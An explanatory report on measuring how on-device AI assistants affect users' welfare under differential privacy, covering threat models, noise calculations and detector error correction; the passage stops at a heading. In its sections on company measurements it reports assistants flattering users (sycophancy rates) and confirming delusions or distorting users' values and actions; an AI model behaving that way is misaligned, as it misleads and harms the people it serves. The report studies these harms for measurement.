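# Measuring how on-device AI assistants affect their users' welfare without collecting their data

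## Background: the question, the parties and the privacy guarantee

An on-device AI assistant keeps its user's data, and does some or all of its processing, on the user's own phone or computer. It is useful largely because it holds a lot of information about one person. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe assistants that anticipate their users' needs and act for them, and that may rely on a graph linking a person's emails, messages, calendar and activity across apps. An assistant's user model is everything it has stored or inferred about its user, such as habits, goals, mood and health.

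A user model may also contain evidence of how the assistant affects its user. For example, it may show that the user has slept less since the late-night conversations began, or has finally kept to a budget. Combined across millions of devices, such evidence would show whom the assistant helps, whom it harms, and by how much. A welfare effect is the difference the assistant makes to how well a person's life goes, compared with how it would have gone without the assistant or with another version of it. The assistant's maker, a regulator or a public health researcher would want to know how these effects are distributed. But the evidence is the same data that an on-device design is supposed to keep private. The question is whether a central system can learn the distribution without anyone seeing an individual's data.

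Most attempts to answer the question rely on differential privacy (DP), a mathematical guarantee that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person in the data used to compute it.

### The device, the server and the analyst

A research prototype illustrates what a user model contains. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built software that monitors a person's screen and writes statements about that person in plain English, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. While one author was drafting the paper, the software recorded with 0.8 confidence that the author was writing a particular section, but with only 0.5 confidence that the author was struggling with the technical evaluation. A welfare measure would need inferences like the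 one about struggling. Eighteen people judged statements that the software had drawn from their email. They rated the statements with the highest confidence 100% accurate, and all statements together about 76% accurate.

The term "on-device" is used loosely. For privacy, who can read the data on a machine matters more than where the machine is. Shaikh and colleagues ran their language model on secure servers, and Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents a persistent memory layer in the cloud that protects a user's data across devices.

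The second party is a central server, which sends a question to the devices and combines their responses. The third is an analyst, who reads the result. Developers already want aggregate statistics about users for engineering reasons. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, give the example of a reply-suggestion feature that people ignore because its suggestions are correct but socially awkward. Developers can't detect this failure just from knowing that the model is running.

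Welfare is harder to observe than awkwardness. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies train assistants on what users approve of in the moment, which often differs from what serves those users over weeks or months. They point out that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the problem that prompted it. Measuring such outcomes requires follow-up, which an assistant that stays with its user all day could in principle do. This is a large part of the appeal of measuring on the device.

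Parts of this arrangement already exist. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a Google system in which phones upload encrypted data, a language model inside sealed hardware answers a question about each item, and the developer receives only noisy totals. The voice recorder on Google's Pixel phones uses the system to sort transcripts by topic. But Lagzdin and Ramage also give "is the user frustrated?" as an example question, and a question about distress would be only slightly different.

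### Who might pry, and who might cheat

Three groups might try to learn about a user from the data collected. The most obvious is the operator, the company that runs the server, along with any employee or analyst who can query it. The second is outsiders, including hackers, governments and anyone who reads a published figure. The third, which is easy to forget, is other users. They know what their own devices sent, so they can pool that knowledge and subtract their contributions from a total to learn about the remaining users.

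In the privacy design for its On-Device Personalization system, Google trusts only the user's own device and a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is sealed hardware that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. Google treats everyone else, including the developer and all other users, as possible attackers who may all collude. It also assumes that an attacker may have unlimited computing power and any amount of side information about the target.

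Some parties may cheat as well as pry. Users, or people posing as users, can send false reports. An operator can add less noise than it advertised or describe a weak privacy setting as a strong one. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, partly because a lack of standards made vendors' claims hard to assess.

### A running example

Suppose 10 million devices each store a yes/no record of whether the user showed a sign of serious distress in a given week. The answer is yes for 15,000 users, or 0.15%, the rate OpenAI has reported for signs of suicidal planning among ChatGPT's weekly users. The analyst wants to know the prevalence, which is the share of users who showed a sign of distress that week.

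Even with no privacy protection, the figure has some error. If we treat the 10 million people as a random sample of everyone who might use the assistant, the standard error of a share p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.0015 and n = 10,000,000, this is about 0.0012 percentage points, or 122 people on a count of 15,000. We can judge any privacy method by comparing the noise it adds with this sampling error. Noise of a few dozen people would add very little to the error, whereas noise of 15,000 people would be as large as the count itself and make it useless.

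### Differential privacy

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something about it. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in the presence or absence of one record. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, state the standard definition: M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

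Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness in M. Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the inequality holds in both directions. Any result the analyst publishes would have been almost as likely if any one person had not taken part.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much including one person's data can change the probability of any output. The probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) notes that the literature recommends values below 1 and that practitioners often use larger ones.

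Delta (δ) is an allowance for outcomes in which the ε bound fails, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that published each person's raw record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 10 million people and δ = 1/10,000,000, it would expose one person on average. Designers, including Google, therefore set δ far below one over the number of users. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure DP.

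The privacy unit is what counts as one "record" in the definition, which might be one upload, one user's week, or everything a user ever sends. Kazan and colleagues report that real deployments mostly protect either a whole user or one user's day. The same ε is a much weaker guarantee when it covers one day than when it covers everything the user ever sends. In the running example, the unit is one user's answer for one week.

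To meet the definition, a procedure has to add noise in proportion to a statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the statistic. A count of yes answers has sensitivity 1. Pathiraja and Reiter describe the usual method for pure DP, the Laplace mechanism, which computes the true value and adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. For the distress count at ε = 1, the scale is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, which is negligible compared with the sampling error of 122 people.

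Many statistics have no natural limit on what one person can add. A single user might, for example, contribute thousands of minutes to the total time spent talking to an assistant at night. In such cases the designer sets a contribution bound. If each device reports at most 300 minutes a week, the sensitivity is 300. A low bound keeps the noise small but understates use by the heaviest users, who may well be the people a welfare study is about. The noise calculation depends only on the bound, whatever the question is about. In Lagzdin and Ramage's system, a developer may therefore change the language model's question freely, and even a question designed to single out one user would yield a total that does not reveal that person.

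Under basic composition, the ε and δ values of separate releases about the same people add up. If the operator publishes the distress figure every week at ε = 1, each user's total after a year is ε = 52. The corresponding bound, e^52, is about 4 × 10²², which gives effectively no protection. An operator can instead set a privacy budget, which caps the total, and divide it among the releases. A yearly budget of ε = 1 allows ε = 1/52 each week and raises the standard deviation of the weekly noise to about 74 people. That is still below the sampling error, provided that a trusted party adds the noise once to each week's total count. Tighter composition theorems give a smaller total ε for long series than simple addition does.

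Post-processing the noisy count does not weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as no one goes back to the private answers. Once the count is released, anyone may divide it by 10 million, round it, plot it or compare it with hospital records.

### What ε means for one person

An abstract ratio of probabilities is hard to judge, but it translates into a statement about belief. Suppose an observer wants to know whether one particular user was in distress that week. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the published figure equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio: how probable that figure is if the user's answer is yes, divided by how probable it is if the answer is no. In a count, a "no" adds zero, so the total is the same as if the person were absent. DP with δ = 0 therefore caps the ratio at e^ε, and

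posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds.

The table shows the highest probability an observer could reach, first if they start from the population rate and then if they start from 50%.

| ε | e^ε | Ceiling from a prior of 0.15% | Ceiling from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.17% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.41% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.9% | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 18% | 99% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 97% | over 99.99% |

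At ε = 1, a stranger who knows nothing about the user would end up less than 0.5% confident in the suspicion. An employer who already thought it 50% likely could become up to 73% confident. At ε = 10, the formula rules out very little. These are worst-case limits, and a typical observer of a typical release would learn far less.

Pathiraja and Reiter propose that a data holder first decide how large a rise in the odds it can tolerate, allowing a larger rise where the starting odds are low, and then calculate the ε that respects those limits. If the operator in the running example would accept at most a doubling of the odds, ε must be no more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

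The bound depends on an assumption about what else the observer knows. If learning one person's answer would change the observer's beliefs about everyone else's, as it might with members of one household or patients with a contagious disease, the observer can learn more about that person from the total than the formula allows. Kazan and colleagues address this by assuming the observer already knows every record except the target's. *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008) instead allows any prior beliefs. It compares what the observer concludes from the real release with what the same observer would have concluded if the person's data had been left out, and proves that under pure DP these conclusions differ by at most e^ε − 1, about 0.105 at ε = 0.1.

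When δ is above zero, (ε, δ) is a weaker guarantee than "the pure guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ", as Kazan and colleagues show with an example. A manager thinks it 50% likely that one employee complained, then sees a noisy summary of a staff survey. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the manager's belief must end between 48% and 52%. With δ = 10⁻⁷, Kazan and colleagues can promise that range only with a probability of at least 99%, whereas 1 − δ would be 99.99999%.

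DP also does not protect people from harm caused by findings about groups they belong to. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer will consider every smoker a higher risk, including those who never took part. Similarly, a finding that heavy night-time users of an assistant are often in distress would lead others to suspect distress in every heavy night-time user. The guarantee covers only what a person's own data add to the result, not what the result implies about people like them, because the purpose of the study is to learn such things.

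### Privacy of the computation and privacy of the output

The discussion so far covers only what a published result reveals. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* stresses that DP protects only a program's output, so it provides no protection if someone hacks the server where the sensitive data are stored.

A complete design therefore has to provide both input privacy and output privacy. Input privacy, or privacy of the computation, means that no one sees the individual reports while the system is combining them. Encryption, sealed hardware and secure aggregation can provide it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many reports and nothing else about them. Output privacy means that the result does not expose individuals, and DP provides it. Neither kind of privacy can replace the other. For example, even if the computation is perfectly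 secret, releasing exact totals can reveal a person's answer, because two totals taken with and without that person differ by exactly that answer.

Keeping raw data on the device does not guarantee privacy either, because anything computed from private data can reveal some of it. In federated learning, devices train a shared AI model by sending in adjustments to it while their raw data stay on the device. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* reviews experiments in which researchers recovered near-perfect copies of training images from those adjustments alone.

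Where the noise is added depends on whom users have to trust. In central DP, a trusted party or machine holds the reports and adds noise once, to the total, which gives the most accurate answer. In local DP, each device adds noise to its own report before sending it, so users need not trust the server, but the noise from millions of devices accumulates. In distributed DP, each device adds a little noise and secure aggregation reveals only the sum, which contains enough combined noise to provide the full privacy guarantee.

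### Six premises

The argument that a central system can succeed depends on six claims, which must all be true for the same question and the same population.

1. *The device can measure something that tracks welfare.* Serious distress is rare, and this makes small error rates expensive. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the users who are not in distress would produce about 100,000 false alarms beside 15,000 real cases.

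2. *The reporting devices represent the population.* Suppose one user in ten never reports and distress in that group runs at 0.30%, twice the rate among the rest. The true prevalence is then 0.165%, and the published 0.15% is off by twelve standard errors. Adding more devices of the same kind would not help.

3. *A system can compute a total with no one seeing a single report.* Of the six, this one has the most engineering behind it, and Google has such systems in use. They still depend on assumptions about hardware or about how many participants are honest. Gascón and Raykova acknowledge that researchers regularly find new ways to extract information from sealed hardware, and they add a cryptographic layer for that reason.

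4. *The noise leaves the total accurate enough.* For one national count under central DP it clearly does. The doubt concerns noise that each device adds for itself, small groups, and figures that the operator publishes week after week.

5. *The analyst can infer effects as well as levels.* A prevalence of 0.15% is compatible with an assistant that drives people to distress, one that comforts people who were already distressed, and one that does neither. Telling these apart requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

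6. *The guarantee and the estimate survive dishonest parties.* DP limits how far one report can move the total, but it does not make the report true. In the running example, 1,500 fake devices answering yes would raise the measured prevalence by a tenth, again about twelve standard errors.

Measuring welfare, getting a representative sample and identifying causes would be hard even if every user handed over a full diary. Privacy makes all three harder because it removes the usual ways of checking the data. An operator who cannot see individual reports cannot examine them for forgery, compare them with a clinician's opinion, or follow up with the people who never replied.

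## What a device can measure about its user's welfare

A device can measure welfare only if someone has decided what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most theories fall into three groups.

On the felt-experience account, which philosophers call hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. A device following this account would record the user's mood, ideally by asking at random moments, since people remember their feelings poorly. On the preference-satisfaction account, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, or would want if they were well informed. The device would record the user's goals and check later whether the user has reached them and still cares about them. On the objective-goods account, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Lists of these goods usually include health, friendship, knowledge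 and control over one's own life, so the device would record things like sleep and time with friends.

These records can conflict. If a user spent every evening for two months talking to an assistant, enjoyed it, and stopped seeing friends, the mood record would improve while the friendship record got worse. The goal record could go either way, depending on whether the user had wanted more company or more quiet. More data would not resolve the conflict, so the study's designer has to choose an account of welfare and state which one. Serious distress, the condition in the running example, avoids most of this problem because it is bad on all three accounts.

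Working definitions often mix accounts of welfare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. It defines values as lasting principles, not passing preferences, so the two tests that involve values are close to an informed version of preference satisfaction. The test of accurate belief is closer to an objective good, because a false belief counts as disempowering even if the person is happy with it.

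### Questionnaires, behaviour and conversations

The most direct signal is the user's answers to a short questionnaire. On the PHQ-8, people report how often they have had each of eight symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and a score of 10 or more out of 24 indicates at least moderate symptoms. An assistant could ask these questions and keep the answers on the device. But questionnaires take time, many people stop answering them, and people in the worst state may be the first to stop.

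A phone can log when its screen goes dark at night, how far its owner walks and how long each app stays open, all without any effort from the user. These records are hard to interpret. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours straight. Fifteen minutes of use could be help with homework or a conversation about self-harm. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as evidence that its measures work, but many of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway.

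A language model can also read conversations and answer a fixed question about each, such as whether the user seems lonely. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much conversations and their timing reveal about depression symptoms. In the study, 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada donated their ChatGPT histories and completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. The 195 people who scored 10 or more held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. A language model labelled 5.7% of their conversations as being about mental health, compared with 3.1% for everyone else.

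The averages clearly differ, but the two groups overlap so much that the signals are weak evidence about any one person. The best classifier that Sehgal and colleagues trained on users' language had an AUROC of 0.591, which means it rates a random high scorer as more likely to be depressed than a random low scorer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 49% of the high scorers, but only 34% of the people it flagged were high scorers, compared with 25% of the whole sample. The classifier used counts of words and word categories, so a current language model reading the whole history might do better.

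A device could also measure welfare better by combining signals. Sehgal and colleagues point out that late-night use may reflect insomnia, loneliness, shift work or caring for someone. An assistant with access to the calendar could often rule out shift work, unlike someone reading only the chat history.

### How a user model is built

The General User Model, a prototype by Shaikh and colleagues that writes statements about its user, shows how software can combine such signals. For each statement, a language model writes out its reasoning and assigns a confidence score and a rate of decay, which is slow for "is a PhD student" and fast for "is debugging a memory leak". The software then searches for related older statements and revises them using the new evidence.

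Revision is useful, but it can produce claims that the observations don't support. In an example from the paper, the software first recorded that the user periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, and then that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with confidence 6 out of 10. It revised this to say that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 10, which turned two uncertain observations about behaviour into a certain claim about the user's state of mind. In the same way, the software could see some late nights and a cancelled dinner and record with high confidence that the user is isolated.

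Shaikh and colleagues checked the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the statement was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that could not search its older statements scored 0.36. However, about 76% of the statements were accurate, so giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18. The confidence scores are therefore sensible on average but don't separate true statements from false ones very well. One participant found that the software had treated the contents of a phishing email as the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence, so a scam email could corrupt a welfare record even if the scammer didn't intend it to.

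*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, Coco, that moves the observing part of such a system from servers onto the user's own machine. Coco takes screenshots, and a language model summarises what the user did, infers their immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. Coco stores each summary with its time and uses Shaikh and colleagues' method to derive longer-lasting statements, each linked to the summaries that support it. Raw screen content need not leave the machine, because the observer runs on a single high-end graphics card or a small desktop AI computer, though both have far more computing power than a phone.

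Coco also learns from its user. It counts an offer of help as correct if the user accepts it and as a mistake if the user dismisses it. To find times when it should have offered help but did not, it looks back for signs that the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. In a week-long study with 10 people, Coco's average F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that were wanted with the share of wanted offers that it made, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Coco had become much better at predicting when people want help, but a record of accepted offers does not show whether the help did them any good.

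### What companies measure centrally

Companies that hold conversations on their own servers already publish the kind of figures a private system would have to produce. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (the figure used in the running example), and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the categories. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the rates still hold, each of the 0.15% categories includes about 1.35 million people a week.

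OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, and found that they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. A welfare measure would need the equivalent figure for judgments about users themselves, such as whether they were in distress. If experts disagreed as often about users' states, there would be no firm standard for calling a detector 99% accurate.

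Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using a tool that shows researchers summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. A conversation alone rarely reveals what a user truly values, so they measured the potential for harm. A conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. It has severe potential for value-judgement distortion if the user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant, and for action distortion if the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. Anthropic reports severe potential for reality distortion in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value-judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100 and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About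 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

They also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to say so.

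The two companies' figures aren't comparable. OpenAI counted users in a certain state, and Anthropic counted conversations in which the assistant behaved in a way that could cause harm. Participants in a workshop summarised in Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* wanted researchers to make this distinction between harmful outcomes and the mechanisms that produce them. Counting people can also give a very different figure from counting conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and an Anthropic estimate that 2.9% of Claude conversations are emotional in nature. Both can be true, since many people may have such conversations only occasionally. A study of how harm is distributed across a population needs to count people, which is easy when each device has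 one main user.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, users asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user too readily, in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who the person would have asked instead.

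### Approval ratings

Asking users whether they liked a reply would be the easiest way to measure welfare, but approval did not track welfare as Sharma and colleagues define it. They compared the thumbs up and thumbs down that Claude users gave to responses with their own classifications of the conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation.

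Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted on distorted values or on Claude's advice. This might suggest that ratings reflect harm once it has happened, but the evidence is partly circular. The classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Ratings stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it, presumably because they did not know they had been misled.

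The comparison has weaknesses, because people choose whether to leave a rating, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The felt-experience account concerns how a person feels over weeks, and a rating covers only the conversation, although a hedonist could object that a thumbs up records a pleasant moment and that pleasant moments count. Ratings also fall short on the other two accounts, because a user can approve of a reply that defeats their own goals or damages a friendship. Ratings therefore can't be the main welfare measure on any of the three accounts, but they may help show which replies are confusing or useless. Coco's record of accepted and dismissed offers has the same limits.

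An on-device assistant could ask for a second rating a week later, when the user knows how the message or decision turned out. That would detect regret, but not false beliefs the user still holds.

### How classifier errors distort a rare condition

Suppose each of the 10 million devices in the running example runs a detector for serious distress. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of distressed users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it leaves 99% of other users unflagged. Of the 15,000 users in distress, it flags 12,000 and misses 3,000. It also flags 1% of the other 9,985,000 users, which is 99,850 people. In total it flags 111,850 people, of whom only about one in nine is in distress. That total is 1.12% of users, more than seven times the true prevalence of 0.15%.

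OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A low flag rate does limit how many false alarms there can be. Anthropic's classifier rated 0.076% of conversations as severe for reality distortion, so its specificity for that rating must be at least about 99.92%. But the share of those flags that are correct could still be anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

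Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 English conversations. It gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure how often the classifier falsely flags problems this rare. Errors of one level can also greatly inflate the rate of the higher level when the lower level is more common. About 1 conversation in 245 had moderate potential for reality distortion. If the classifier wrongly rated one in ten of these as severe, those errors would account for about half of the severe ratings.

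When the error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them. Let p be the true prevalence, q the share of users flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged users consist of true cases and false alarms:

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.011185 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001185 / 0.79 = 0.0015, the true 0.15%. The formula uses only the total, so applying it to a differentially private count is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

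However, the correction is very sensitive to the specificity. The table shows the effect of assuming a specificity of 99% when the real figure is slightly different. The true prevalence is 0.15% in every row.

| Real specificity | Share of users flagged | Corrected prevalence, assuming 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 1.62% | 0.78% |
| 98.9% | 1.22% | 0.28% |
| 99.0% | 1.12% | 0.15% |
| 99.1% | 1.02% | 0.02% |
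| 99.2% | 0.92% | −0.10% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point nearly doubles the estimate or reduces it almost to zero. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 70% instead of the assumed 80%, the corrected figure would be 0.13%.

A specificity of 98.9% puts the corrected count off by about 12,600 people. The sampling error after correction is about 420 people, and central DP at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of less than two people. For this count, the detector's accuracy matters far more than the noise added for privacy.

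The best remedy is to reduce the number of false alarms. The device could show a short questionnaire only to the users it has flagged, and count only those whose answers also indicate distress. If the questionnaire had the same error rates as the detector and made its mistakes independently, 9,600 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms would remain, so about nine in ten of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two steps together would miss 36% of the people in distress. Independence is also a strong assumption. One group that Anthropic's classifier rated as vulnerable consisted of people writing long role-plays about characters in crisis. A second language model reading the same role-play would probably make the same mistake, but the user's own answers might correct it.

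### Error rates that differ between groups

A single correction for everyone assumes that the detector works equally well for everyone, which may not be true. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took messages from people experiencing distress or suicidal thoughts, varied the identity that the writer disclosed, and compared how six language models responded. The models sometimes attributed the distress to hardship connected with that identity, although nothing in the message supported this. The study did not measure false alarms, but a detector with the same bias might flag some groups too readily. Error rates could also differ by language, and checking the detector on English conversations does not measure its error rates in Hindi or Portuguese.

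Small differences of this kind would produce large false findings. For example, distress might be equally common among speakers of two languages, at 0.15%, while the detector's specificity is 99% in one language and 98.5% in the other. If the analyst assumes 99% for both, the corrected rates are 0.15% and 0.78%. Distress would appear five times as common in the second group, and a company or regulator might act on a difference that does not exist.

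To prevent this, the operator could measure the detector's error rates on a labelled sample of volunteers. Sehgal and colleagues' study is a small example of how that might work. Volunteers in each language or group would agree to share the detector's output and be interviewed by a clinician, while everyone else's data would stay on their devices. Comparing the detector's output with the interviews would give a sensitivity and a specificity for each group, which the analyst would use to correct that group's private total.

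The sample would have to be large. If specificity were 99%, the 571 people in Sehgal and colleagues' study who scored below 10 would give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is too imprecise when an error of a tenth of a point can double the estimated prevalence. Even 10,000 volunteers who were not in distress would leave a standard error of a tenth of a point. Reducing the error in the corrected prevalence to a tenth of the prevalence itself would take about 700,000 of them. Sensitivity is hard to measure because 766 people chosen at random would include only about one in serious distress. Recruiting through clinics would find more cases, but people in treatment may talk about their distress more openly, which would make the detector look better than it is.

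Interviewing only the volunteers whom the detector flags would need a much smaller sample. Prevalence can also be calculated as the share of flags that are correct, multiplied by the share of all users flagged and divided by the sensitivity. If the sensitivity is known, about 830 interviews would reduce the error to a tenth of the prevalence, and about 74,000 volunteers would produce that many flags. But the share of correct flags depends on how common distress is, so this method works only if distress is as common among the volunteers as among everyone else. People who volunteer for a mental health study may well differ in this respect. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, a quarter had at least moderate symptoms of depression.

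Calibration also goes out of date. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or only more willing to talk about it. The detector can also change, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with its past ones. If a software update lowered the specificity from 99.0% to 98.9%, distress would seem to have nearly doubled. The operator would therefore need to test each new version on volunteers before using it to track a trend.

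## Local differential privacy: noise added on each device

To avoid revealing whether its user showed a sign of distress, a device using local differential privacy randomises its recorded answer before sending it to the server. The server receives only these randomised answers, but an analyst can still use them to estimate the proportion of users who showed such a sign.

### Randomized response

The method comes from survey research. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed that people asked about an embarrassing trait use a spinner that the interviewer could not see. The spinner pointed either to the group with the trait or to the group without it, and the person said only whether it pointed to their own group. A "yes" revealed little about that person, but an interviewer who knew the spinner's odds could estimate from all the answers how common the trait was.

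Ohnishi and Awan (2023), in *Locally Private Causal Inference for Randomized Experiments*, give the modern version. The device sends the true answer with probability

t = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, t is about 0.73, so 27% of reports are false. A user in distress is t/(1 − t) = e^ε times as likely to send "yes" as any other user, which is the largest ratio the guarantee allows. Formally, a randomising procedure Q satisfies ε-local DP if, for any two possible answers x and x′ and any set S of possible reports,

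Pr[Q(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Q(x′) ∈ S].

*Estimating Numerical Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that local differential privacy hides what the user answered but not that the user took part.

The randomised answer acts like a detector whose sensitivity and specificity both equal t. If a share y of the reports are "yes", the Rogan–Gladen correction therefore estimates the prevalence p as

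p̂ = (y − (1 − t)) / (2t − 1).

Here the analyst knows the error rates exactly, because the designer chose them. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and its variance is

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n + e^ε / (n(e^ε − 1)²).

The term p(1 − p)/n is the ordinary sampling error, and the rest comes from the false answers.

In the running example at ε = 1, about 11,000 of the 15,000 users in distress would report "yes", as would about 2,685,000 users who were not in distress. The total would be about 6,900 higher than if no one were in distress, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1,400. After the correction, the standard error is about 0.030 percentage points, or 3,000 people, compared with noise of 1.4 people under central DP with the same ε. The 95% interval runs from 0.09% to 0.21%.

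With an interval that wide, the analyst would learn that serious distress exists and is uncommon, but would probably miss a rise of a third from one week to the next. These figures also assume a perfect detector. If the detector had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, correcting for its mistakes would widen the interval to between 0.07% and 0.23%, even if the analyst knew both rates exactly.

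### The price of accuracy on rare harms

The noise is the same size whether a condition is common or rare. An error of 0.03 percentage points hardly matters for a condition that affects 10% of users, but for one that affects 0.15%, it is a fifth of the prevalence. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of devices, a condition ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many devices for the same relative accuracy. At ε = 1, estimating a prevalence of 0.015% with a standard error of a tenth of that figure would take about 4 billion devices, compared with about 670,000 without noise.

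The table again uses a prevalence of 0.15%. It shows how many devices the analyst needs for a standard error of one-tenth of that prevalence, and how confident an observer who starts from the population rate could become that a particular user is in distress.

| ε | Devices needed | Highest posterior from a prior of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 174 million | 0.25% |
| 1 | 41 million | 0.4% |
| 2 | 8.1 million | 1.1% |
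| 4 | 0.9 million | 7.6% |
| 6 | 177,000 | 38% |
| 8 | 81,000 | 82% |
| No noise | 67,000 | 100% |

In central DP, an observer who sees only a total would rarely get close to the highest posterior, which is a worst case. With randomized response, an operator who sees the individual reports reaches it for every user whose device sends "yes". At ε = 8, the 81,000 devices would send about 150 "yes" reports, of which about 122 would be true. An operator who could link these reports to accounts would have a list of users, 82% of whom were in distress.

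The number of devices needed and the probability that a "yes" is true both depend on ε. When the prevalence p is low and ε is fairly large, the variance from false answers is about e^−ε/n and the sampling variance is about p/n, where n is the number of devices. The two are equal when e^ε = 1/p. A "yes" then raises the odds of distress from about p to about p × e^ε = 1, a probability of 50%. So the noise falls to the level of sampling error only once a "yes" is as likely to be true as false. For a prevalence of 0.15%, this requires an ε of about 6.5. An operator who wants accurate figures on a rare harm, and can't recruit tens of millions of devices, has to weaken the privacy protection.

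### A guarantee that needs no trust in the server

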